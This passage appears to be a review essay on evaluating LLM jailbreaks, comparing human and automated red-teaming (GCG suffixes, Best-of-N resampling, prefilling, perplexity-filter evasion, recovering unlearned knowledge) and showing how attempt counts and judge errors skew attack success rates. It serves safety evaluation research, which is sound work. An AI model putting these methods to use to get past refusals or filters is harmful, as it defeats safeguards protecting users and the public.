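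On HarmBench requests, 91.6% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn, but this doesn't prove that the extra turns caused the success, since the testers didn't have to try a single turn. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *One-Shot is Enough* that single prompts condensed from these conversations succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time on other models. Conversation may therefore matter more for finding a jailbreak than for delivering it, because a person can see which part of a request sets off a refusal and change only that part.

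Later benchmarks have not settled the question. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared conversations with single adversarial prompts that had the same harmful aims and found that the conversations exposed more weaknesses. But *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that one multi-turn attack may beat another because of better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or just a larger search budget. The Scale AI testers had an advantage in all three, so their results are also hard to attribute to any one of them.

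The successful conversations became the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) dataset. It contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, with the tester's notes on tactics and timing. The team removed the models' replies and many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Han and colleagues share the rest with researchers who apply for access, under a non-commercial licence. Researchers still use the dataset as evidence for this view. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), for example, cites it to show that skilled people exploit conversation in ways that single-turn automation does not reproduce.

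### Knowledge that a model was supposed to have lost

Li and colleagues also tested a different kind of safeguard, machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that the model can't reveal it even if it stops refusing. They applied an unlearning method called RMU to Llama 3 8B and wrote 43 open-ended questions based on a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could be misused.

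Their testers recovered answers to these questions at a rate 39.6 percentage points higher than the best single automated attack and 25.6 points higher than all six combined. There were only 43 questions, so the second gap amounts to 11 questions.

This is weaker evidence than the HarmBench results for comparing people with machines. The testers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to finish within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and let them choose which questions to attempt. The testers spent 240 hours in total, and human graders marked all the answers. But the result matters for judging the defence. If a person can get the knowledge out through conversation, the model still has it, and the failure of the automated attacks was not evidence that the unlearning had worked.

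### How a search can miss an attack that exists

A tester can check whether an automated attack is too weak to trust by giving it a problem with a known solution and seeing whether it finds one. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) did this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, shortly before GCG appeared.

They had first tried two existing gradient-based attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on chat models to make them produce specific toxic words. The better attack succeeded against Vicuna in at most 8% of cases, which could have meant either that the model was robust or that the attacks were poor.

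Carlini and colleagues built test cases from GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They put up to a million different token strings in front of a piece of ordinary text and recorded which token the model produced next. They then picked a very rare result, with a probability of about one in a million, and tested whether the attacks could find a string that produced it. Since their own trial and error had already found one, any failure meant that the attack had missed a string that existed.

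Every case was solvable, but at the intended length ARCA solved only 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Allowing the attacks to change ten times as many tokens raised these figures to only 30.6% and 9.5%.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images as well as text, and succeeded every time. Some of these models used Vicuna as their language model, so Vicuna could produce toxic output if it received the right signal. This did not prove that a working text attack existed, because an image can create signals that no text can. But they predicted that a better search would find one, and GCG soon did. Mazeika and colleagues later measured a 65.5% success rate for GCG on a version of Vicuna. They tested harmful requests rather than toxic words, but their result still showed that the earlier failed text attacks were a poor guide to the model's safety.

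GCG is much stronger than ARCA or GBDA, so these test results don't show how often GCG fails. A study that gave models a deliberately trivial rule provides better evidence of that.

### The Purple Problem

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, trained three 7-billion-parameter models never to write the word "purple". The judge could make no mistakes, because it only had to check whether the word appeared in the reply. The training also appeared to work perfectly, as the best version of each model never used the word when answering 285 new questions designed to draw it out.

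Kim and colleagues then attacked the models with GCG and found that the search needed more resources as the defence improved. For one of the models, an early Llama tuned to follow instructions, a 20-token suffix and 100 rounds of search were enough before the training. Afterwards, the search needed a suffix of at least 100 tokens and about 500 rounds. For the other two models, Kim and colleagues used 100 to 200 tokens and 1,000 to 1,500 rounds after the training. With these larger searches, GCG suffixes made all three trained models say "purple" at least 96.5% of the time.

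Kim and colleagues next trained the models on examples that included GCG suffixes. The models then resisted every new suffix in the test set, but those suffixes had all come from searches on the previous version of each model. When the researchers ran the search again on the newly trained Llama, with 300 tokens and 2,300 rounds, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 91.3%. On Vicuna it rose to 100%.

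HarmBench's default is a 20-token suffix and 500 steps. Kim and colleagues say that a search without the extra length and steps could still have succeeded, but was less likely to. These models might well have looked safe in a standard test.

Llama 2 7B Chat was harder to break, and the starting point of the search mattered here too. Kim and colleagues experimented by hand until they found phrases that got the model close to the forbidden word, then started the search from those instead of the usual row of exclamation marks. This broke the first trained version. After the further training on suffixes, the best they could get was the word in odd capital letters, which did not count. They finally reached 92.3% by removing the chat formatting around the user's message, which an ordinary user of a chat service can't do. So it remains unclear whether the model was robust in normal use or the search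 had failed again.

Even simpler changes defeated other defences. One filter caught every GCG suffix by blocking text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Kim and colleagues put several copies of an ordinary paragraph in front of the prompt, which made the text probable enough on average to pass. The attack success rate rose from 0% to between 75.8% and 100%, depending on the model. The original attack had failed only because nobody had designed it to get past the filter.

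Avoiding one word is a different task from recognising harmful requests, and it might be harder in some ways because the word has many innocent uses. The study doesn't show how often a low GCG success rate on a real safety test is misleading, but it does show that a defence can score 100% against GCG and close to zero against the same algorithm with a longer suffix and a fresh search.

### A better goal for the search

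*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence of search failure on RR, one of the defences in the Scale AI experiment. GCG at its default settings succeeded on 2% of 200 HarmBench requests against the RR version of Llama 3 8B, close to the 2.9% that Li and colleagues had measured.

They suspected that GCG was optimizing for the wrong goal, since a model may begin its reply agreeably without giving harmful help. In one of their examples, GCG raised a Google model's probability of producing the desired opening to more than 60%, but the model then completed the sentence harmlessly.

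Their version kept the 20-token suffix and the 500 rounds but changed how the search scored its candidates. In each round, the target model wrote several replies, a judge model rated how harmful they were, and the search favoured suffixes that made the harmful replies more likely. The success rate rose from 2% to 23% against RR, and from 35% to 73% against Llama 3 8B without the added defence.

In another test, the researchers gave the search a harmful reply from the undefended model as an example to aim for, and the success rate against RR reached 50%. That figure covers only requests on which the attack had already worked against the undefended model, so it does not estimate the success rate on the full set. The search also used the same judge that scored the final results, so some of its gains could come from exploiting that judge's mistakes.

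Even the 23% from a single improved search is almost three times the 8.3% that Scale AI's ensemble of six attacks reached on RR, though the two tests used somewhat different requests. Li and colleagues describe the ensemble as an upper bound on the success of automated attacks, but it is an upper bound only for those six attacks as they ran them. The higher figure strengthens the case that standard automated tests make models look too safe, but it weakens any claim that only people can find the jailbreaks those tests miss.

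Standard tests remained weak after newer models replaced the ones in these experiments. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues criticised developers for still testing defences with old prompts or with generic attacks that used little compute. Skilled people, including entrants in a competition the researchers had organised, continued to get past those defences.

### Why the two rates are not a fair contest

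Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison and say that their results do not prove human testing superior. Time limited the people and computing steps limited the algorithms, and there is no natural way to convert one limit into the other. The testers could hold conversations, while GCG and AutoPrompt could use the model's weights. Human testing also cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result. Second and third attempts also raise the human success rate, and that increase needs a separate correction.

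Some of the differences put the human attackers at a disadvantage. A real attacker usually wants help with one or two things, not 240, and could spend days on them or recruit others, so the human success rates are also lower limits.

These objections apply to the size of the gap and its cause, but a working jailbreak still works however much time or money went into finding it. The people broke RR on 124 of the 240 requests, and the six automated attacks broke it on 20. A developer who relied on the automated results would therefore have missed working jailbreaks for at least 104 requests with RR and at least 157 with LAT.

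## The view that hand-written attacks make a model look safer than it is

A low attack success rate for human testers, like one for an algorithm, is only a lower limit on the model's vulnerability. The testers may have failed because the model's refusals are sound, or because none of them typed an input that would have worked. People who hold this view think such inputs are common but human testers are unlikely to find them, because a working suffix can look like 20 tokens of nonsense. In 2023, Zou and colleagues observed that developers trained models mainly to resist people typing natural language, and suspected this would not be enough against faster, automated attacks.

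### Stock prompts and suffixes on Llama 2

Llama 2 Chat is the clearest early case. Meta had people attack the model by hand over several rounds and retrained it on the results. Even so, Zou and colleagues used GCG to find a single suffix that got past the 7B version's refusals on 84 of 100 new requests.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on HarmBench's 400 text requests. Against the 7B version, GCG succeeded 32.5% of the time and stock human-written prompts 0.8%. When requests came with background text, the rates were 58.0% and 2.8%. GCG succeeded at similar rates against the larger versions, with 30.0% for the 13B and 37.5% for the 70B. The stock prompts succeeded 1.7% of the time against the 13B and 2.2% against the 70B, slightly less often than plain requests, which succeeded 2.8% of the time against each.

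The conditions favoured GCG, which ran a fresh search for every request with full access to the weights, while the stock prompts were fixed and already public. The figure for the stock prompts is also an average over several prompts per request, not the share of requests for which at least one prompt worked. But these differences seem unlikely to explain all of the fortyfold gap.

GCG's success rate on this model is less certain. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published rates for Llama 2 7B that range from 23.7% to 88%, and suggests that randomness in the search explains much of the spread. The 88% comes from Zou and colleagues and covers only the 25 requests they used to compute the suffix. When they ran a separate search for each request, the rate was 56%.

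Another HarmBench result suggests that unreadable text mattered. AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written jailbreaks by recombining and altering their text, succeeded on 66.0% of requests to Vicuna 7B but only 0.5% of those to Llama 2 7B. Automatically varying these jailbreaks was therefore not enough to get past Llama 2's training.

### A hand-written template with a computed ending

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, combined the two approaches. They wrote a template by hand, with a blank for the harmful request and a set of rules that steered the model towards complying. They refined the rules one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo until the template worked on that model for all 50 test requests, but the same template never worked on Llama 2 7B Chat.

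They then added a 25-token suffix and improved it by random search. In each round, the algorithm changes a few neighbouring tokens and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to start its reply with a particular word of agreement. This requires the model's next-token probabilities but not its gradients. The success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 0% to about 50%. It reached 100% when they started the search for the harder requests from a suffix that had worked on an easier one.

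The table shows the percentage of the 50 requests on which each version succeeded, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model and template | Template alone | Best result with a computed suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, general template | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B, general template | 0 | 100 |
| Gemma 7B, general template | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, general template | 28 | 96 |
| GPT-4o, rewritten template | 72 | 100 |
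| R2D2, general template | 8 | 12 |
| R2D2, template with an example to imitate | 90 | 100 |

An evaluator who tested only the template would have called Llama 2 completely safe, which supports the view that hand-written attacks can mislead. But the reverse happened with R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG. Adding a suffix to the general template barely helped, whereas a different hand-written template succeeded 90% of the time without a suffix. Llama 2 had been trained mainly against human attackers and R2D2 mainly against computed suffixes, and each model was more vulnerable to the part of the attack that its training had covered less.

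The combined attack is partly manual and partly automated. People chose the template, noticed that R2D2 was sensitive to examples and decided where the search should start, while the algorithm found text that no person would have written. The template probably helped on Llama 2 as well, since GCG without one had reached only 54% in earlier work. But the combined attack uses a different algorithm from GCG, so the comparison doesn't isolate the template's effect.

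Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that testing a model with fixed attacks, even a large set of them, can seriously overestimate its robustness. No single method worked well on every model they tested, and they recommended adapting the attack to each one.

### Finding a jailbreak by trying thousands of times

An automated attack can also succeed by trying many versions of a request, without using gradients or probabilities. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of a harmful request while keeping it readable. They sent the altered versions to a model until one got a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 attempts. A language model flagged possible successes, and people checked them.

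This attack succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking Claude once in plain words worked on 0.6% of the requests. The attack needed no skill in conversation, yet it also reached 52% on RR, one of the defences in the Scale AI study. In that study, six other automated attacks had together reached 8.3% on RR, and skilled people had reached 51.7%. The request sets and scoring rules differed, so the near match with the human testers may be a coincidence.

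A person typing one variation a minute would need about 167 hours to make 10,000 attempts at a single request. But between 53% and 71% of the successes against Claude and GPT models took no more than 100 attempts, which a patient person could make by hand.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rose predictably with the number of attempts N:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, so b is about 0.28. Every tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves the left-hand side, so the formula implies a rate of about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the text results at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the rate follows a clean power law, so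 predictions far beyond the tested range are doubtful.

The attack depends heavily on luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. *LIAR* (2024), which introduces a rival attack, argues that people can easily spot the garbled prompts and that a perplexity filter can stop them.

### The Crucible experiment

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of manual and automated attackers. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users over 400 days from February 2024. The attempts were made on Crucible, a free platform with 30 challenges that involve attacking a language model. In a typical challenge, the user had to make a model reveal a secret string, and the platform could verify success exactly.

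Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The rate was 76.9% for purely automated work and 63.1% for a mixture. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0.

That difference in the number of attempts could explain much of the result. Across all users and challenges, 1.97% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, someone making eight attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time, and someone making 472 would almost always succeed. Persistence clearly helps, although real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures and some challenges are much harder than others.

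In one challenge, a model had to protect a hidden database table. One automated session failed 613 times before a slight misspelling of the table's name got the model to reveal the table's contents. Mulla and colleagues think that a person would probably have given up on that approach after a few dozen failures. In another challenge, 9 of the roughly 16 users who automated their attack succeeded, compared with none of the roughly 17 who worked by hand.

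The comparison has serious weaknesses. Users chose their own methods, and people who can write an attack script may also be better attackers. Mulla and colleagues note that users have little reason to write one for a challenge they can solve by hand in minutes. They also had to infer who had used automation. Their initial rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so a user who quickly gave up would usually have counted as a manual failure.

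All seven authors worked at Dreadnode, the AI security company that built Crucible, so they had a commercial interest in the success of automated testing. The study also provides little evidence about suffixes, because its "automated" category included any kind of script and extracting a secret is a different task from getting help with a harmful request. The study mainly supports the narrower claim that people working by hand stop too soon.

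### Why people miss weaknesses

People can test only a limited number of attacks by hand. The Scale AI study allowed up to 30 minutes per request, so one tester would need up to 120 hours to go through its 240 requests once. Mazeika and colleagues argue that manual testing therefore can't explore the full range of unusual situations a model may face.

People also tend to reuse familiar tricks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge in which 51% of roughly 1,365 conversations used impersonation or a fictional scenario. Participants didn't have the time or resources to compute suffixes, but they could paste in existing ones. Conversations that relied mainly on such ready-made triggers succeeded more often than those in any other category.

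Familiar jailbreak tricks may no longer work well. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried 250 prompts on each of seven open models. Role-play prompts got at least partly harmful replies 14.0% of the time, commands to ignore the safety rules 8.0%, and requests in code or disguised spelling 62.3%. These rates are provisional, because Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated the language model that judged the replies, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The judge rated only 7.1% of the replies to disguised requests as fully harmful. If the ranking holds, testers who relied on role play would greatly overestimate the safety of most of these models.

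Developers can train models to refuse jailbreaks that circulate publicly, and HarmBench's results suggest that this happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between the June and November 2023 versions, the success rate of stock hand-written jailbreaks fell from 24.5% to 2.8%. The rate for GCG suffixes transferred from open models rose slightly, from 38.9% to 42.5%, and the rate for plain requests rose from 21.3% to 33.0%. The newer version was therefore more willing to comply in general, but it refused many requests inside a well-known jailbreak that it would have answered without one. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had trained it to recognise those jailbreaks. An evaluator who used only those jailbreaks would have concluded that the model had become much safer.

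An unreadable suffix is hard to find by hand, even with unlimited patience. GCG measures how close each candidate comes to producing the desired opening of the reply, so it can build on small improvements. A person in a chat window usually sees only another refusal, whether the last string almost worked or had no effect.

### Old scripts are a weak test of human skill

A fixed list of old prompts performed badly on Llama 2, but that is weak evidence about what skilled people could have done. The Scale AI testers adapted to each reply, which HarmBench's stock prompts could not do. Andriushchenko and colleagues' template is a better example of human effort, but they developed it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their paper doesn't show how a person working with Llama 2 for half an hour would have done.

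There is good evidence that readable jailbreaks for Llama 2 existed. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues, who used a specially trained language model to rewrite harmful requests as persuasive appeals. The attack succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 2 7B when given ten tries at each, and on 46% when given one. Mazeika and colleagues tested a version without the specially trained model, and it succeeded on 2.7%. The two tests also used different requests and scoring, but the gap suggests that the success of a natural-language attack depends greatly on who or what writes it.

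Public contests have a similar problem. Nasr and colleagues point out that entrants range from experts to beginners, and that most submissions may be spam or come from people with little experience. The average entrant's success rate can therefore make a model look safer than the best entrant's rate would. A low success rate for human attacks might come from testing with old scripts, casual entrants or skilled professionals, and only a low rate for skilled professionals would be reassuring about a determined attacker.

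### How well suffixes carry over to other models

A suffix attack on a closed model usually depends on transfer, and transfer results vary widely. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reported that suffixes computed on Vicuna 7B did much worse on other models. Zou and colleagues had more success with some commercial models, including a rate of 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. In one case, they got a suffix to work on Claude 2 only after a hand-written conversation set up a word game that replaced important terms in the request.

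Zou and colleagues suspected that their success rates on GPT-3.5 were high because Vicuna had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which may have given the two models shared weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) support this idea in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They found that jailbreaks transferred better when they were strong on the original model and when the two models represented text in similar ways. Training the original model to imitate the target's replies to harmless requests also improved transfer. An attacker may therefore be able to build a better stand-in for a closed model without getting a harmful answer from it.

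The combined attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues also transferred unpredictably. They computed suffixes on GPT-4 and used them with their template on Anthropic's models. The attack succeeded on every request to Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but on none to Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) similarly found that suffixes from one model succeeded on 0% to 61% of requests, depending on the target.

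Suffixes transfer even less well to models from 2025. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) computed suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tried them on seven other models. The suffixes succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Within the Qwen family, the rate stayed between about 22% and 36%, even on a model with 235 billion parameters. The experiment used only 20 pairs of tasks and tested prompt injection, so the rates for jailbreaks could differ. But it gives little reason to expect a suffix from an unrelated open model to work on a leading commercial one.

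### Searching newer open models directly

When suffixes fail to transfer to a model, other suffixes might still work on it. Researchers can check this more directly when the model's weights are public. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The attack succeeded on 4.0% of ordinary harmful requests and 12.3% of harmful coding requests, while almost none succeeded without a suffix. On the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the attack's success rates were 39.9% and 63.4%.

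Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to search. They tested only three models, all from different companies, so they can't separate the effects of size and training. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same families and found no link between size and robustness. The search on GPT-OSS-20B also used only 20,000 evaluations (200 rounds of 100 candidates), less than a tenth of GCG's original budget.

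*Sockpuppetting* found GCG no better than plain requests on Gemma and Llama 3.1. It suggests that developers may have trained newer models against this well-known attack, or that its own GCG search may have stopped too early. In tests reported by *Claudini* (2026), tuning GCG's settings brought the search closer to its target, cutting average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. A low GCG success rate on a newer model is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a low success rate for hand-written attacks.

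### Access to the weights

White-box results matter most for models whose weights are public, since anyone can download them and run the search. The developer also can't withdraw every copy if someone finds a universal suffix. The Qwen results suggest that publishing a small model may also help attackers compute suffixes that work on larger, closed models from the same family.

However, an attacker with the weights has easier options than GCG. They can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, or write the opening words of its reply themselves instead of searching for a suffix that produces them. So for an open model, GCG is more useful for testing whether refusals hold against unusual input than for estimating how hard misuse would be.

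The attacks researchers can run on a closed model depend largely on what its programming interface allows. Andriushchenko and colleagues could run their search directly on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o because OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens. They couldn't do this with Anthropic's interface, which returned no probabilities, but it did let users write the start of the model's reply. By combining this feature with their template, they reached a 100% success rate on every Claude model they tested without computing a suffix, although the judge wrongly counted some replies from Claude 2.1 as successes.

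## The view that much of the difference comes from how success is counted

If two evaluations allow different numbers of attempts or use different judges, one can report a much higher attack success rate than the other even when the model is equally vulnerable to both attacks. People who hold this view accept that humans and algorithms often find different jailbreaks, but they doubt that the published rates show how large the difference is.

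People often quote published success rates without the conditions behind them. *M2S* (2025), a paper on condensing conversations into single prompts, compares human conversations that succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests with automated attacks that had single-digit success rates against strong defences. The comparison leaves out how much time and how many tries the people had.

### When two rates are comparable

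Chouldechova and colleagues, who give the fullest version of the argument, liken an attack success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the old one, that is evidence for the new treatment. But if the researchers had followed the new-treatment group for only two years and the other group for three, the same percentages would show very little, however many patients took part.

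Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must measure its quantity accurately.

A jailbreak evaluation measures the probability that an attacker working under stated conditions will achieve a harmful goal drawn from a stated range. That probability depends partly on the rule for combining attempts. An evaluator who counts a request as broken if any of 50 replies is harmful is measuring something different from an evaluator who looks at one reply, so testing more requests won't make their results agree.

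### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. So

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, the chance that 392 attempts all fail is 0.99^392, or about 2%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 98%, even though each attempt still has only a 1% chance of succeeding. The table shows this for other values.

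| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | almost 100% |

Real requests differ in difficulty, and how much they differ affects the success rate over repeated attempts. Suppose two models each comply with 10% of requests on the first attempt. One always complies with the same tenth of the requests and never with the rest, so its rate is still 10% after 50 attempts. The other has a 10% chance of complying with any request on each attempt, so its rate rises to 99.5%. A single-attempt rate can't distinguish these models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates how the chance of success varies across requests and uses that spread to predict the rate for a large number of attempts.

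The number of attempts distorted a well-known comparison. In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed attacking a model by changing only its decoding settings, which control how it chooses each next token. One of these settings is temperature, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 89% for this method and 31% for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

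Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two success rates were calculated differently. GCG ran for 500 steps and then got one reply to its final suffix. The rival method took eight replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. A fairer test would have let GCG try 392 of the suffixes it built during its search. The published figures are not enough to tell which method would have succeeded more often in such a test.

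They then repeated the decoding experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, taking 49 replies to each of 100 requests at every setting. The single-reply success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed but raised the chance for many others from almost zero to a small one. The settings mattered mainly because 49 attempts turned those small chances into successes.

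### Asking the same question again

Resampling means sending an unchanged request repeatedly and keeping the best reply. Chouldechova and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. Sampling 50 replies per request at a temperature of 2.0 gave a success rate of 83%. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that some elaborate jailbreaks may do little better than resending the original request.

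The 83% also overstates how easily the model gives harmful help, because many of the 160 requests were not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues point this out themselves. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test with 50 more plainly harmful requests and a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with none of them when asked once. After 100 replies to each request, the success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge, and about 42% in an informal check by hand. Resampling therefore exposed a real weakness, but how widespread it seemed depended on how the replies were judged.

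Resampling also reaches a limit. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) got at least one harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B on 46% of requests with 50 samples each, and on 65% with 1,000. If every request had been equally difficult, 46% at 50 samples would imply almost 100% at 1,000. Some requests evidently succeed very rarely, and an attacker needs a better prompt for those.

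*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every repeated attempt works, which is stricter than requiring at least one success. An attack with a 90% chance per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but would succeed all ten times only 35% of the time. The stricter rule measures how reliable a jailbreak is. Someone who needs only one set of harmful instructions can ask again, so the more lenient rule usually measures that danger better, if the number of attempts is realistic.

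### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Even with the same number of attempts, a judge can make two attacks look different. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that an evaluator should expect to measure is

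expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose a hand-written prompt and a computed suffix each actually succeed on 20 of 100 requests. For the hand-written prompt, the judge correctly counts 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 5% of the failures as successes, giving a total of 18 + 4 = 22. For the suffix, it also counts 90% of the successes but wrongly counts 25% of the failures, giving a total of 18 + 20 = 38. The suffix seems almost twice as effective, though the two attacks worked equally often.

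This example is hypothetical, but Chouldechova and colleagues give a reason to expect something like it. A suffix may confuse a model into giving a rambling or invented reply that is neither a refusal nor real help, and common judges sometimes count such replies as successes. Errors could also make the suffix look worse. If the judge recognised only 60% of successful suffix attacks and wrongly counted 5% of the failures, the reported total would be 16 successes.

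Reporting a judge's overall accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is 80% accurate on the replies of two models with a true success rate of 50% each. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the result by rearranging the formula:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

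For the suffix above, this gives (0.38 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.20, the true rate. But the evaluator has to measure the judge's errors separately for each attack and each model by having people label a sample of the replies, which few jailbreak studies do.

False positives distort the measured success rate most when a model is very safe or the attacker tries many times. If the true rate is 2%, and a judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success in 50 harmless replies is 39.5%.

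### Evidence that judges favour some attacks

Nguyen and colleagues give a direct example using GCG and the LLM-driven attack PAIR. The table shows the percentage of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat on which each method succeeded, according to three judges. The keyword judge counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The classifier was trained on human preferences between replies. The third judge, the language model Qwen3, rated how specific and convincing each reply was.

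| Method | Keyword judge | Trained classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 88 | 60 | 8 |
| GCG | 34 | 4 | 18 |
| Translation into less common languages | 92 | 50 | 2 |
| Plain request | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PAIR easily beats GCG according to two of the judges but loses according to the third, by only four requests to nine. Nobody has checked these Qwen3 ratings against human labels. Still, an evaluator could have drawn opposite conclusions about computed and LLM-driven attacks from the same experiment, depending on the judge.

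The translation attack shows how a keyword judge can go wrong. It sends the request in a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translates the reply back into English. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of 50 final replies from another model, Vicuna, merely translated the request. These replies contained no refusal, so the keyword judge counted them as successes, but they gave the attacker no help.

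More sophisticated judges are also unreliable on replies to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on replies to GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and two other methods. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's judge, which had agreed with people about 93% of the time in its developers' tests, was right on as few as 45% of the replies that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests. This comparison exaggerates how often judges fail in ordinary use, because the researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge.

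Responses that are hard to score can determine which attack appears most successful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries thousands of random variations of a request, had the highest success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. This doesn't overturn the Best-of-N results that Hughes and colleagues reported, since they had people check the apparent successes.

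Judges can also mark successful attacks as failures. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of harmful replies could raise the share a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A defence that changes how a model writes might therefore make the model seem safer than it is.

The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an example from the appendix of the paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues. With a rule-based judge, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

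### Whether a successful jailbreak is useful

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe becoming suspicious of high reported success rates when they tried to reproduce a jailbreak that translated requests to GPT-4 into Scots Gaelic. Its inventors had reported a 43% success rate and shown the beginning of an apparently dangerous answer. Souly and colleagues got full answers that were mostly vague or incoherent.

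They built a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, called StrongREJECT, with a judge that measures how much a reply would help the attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

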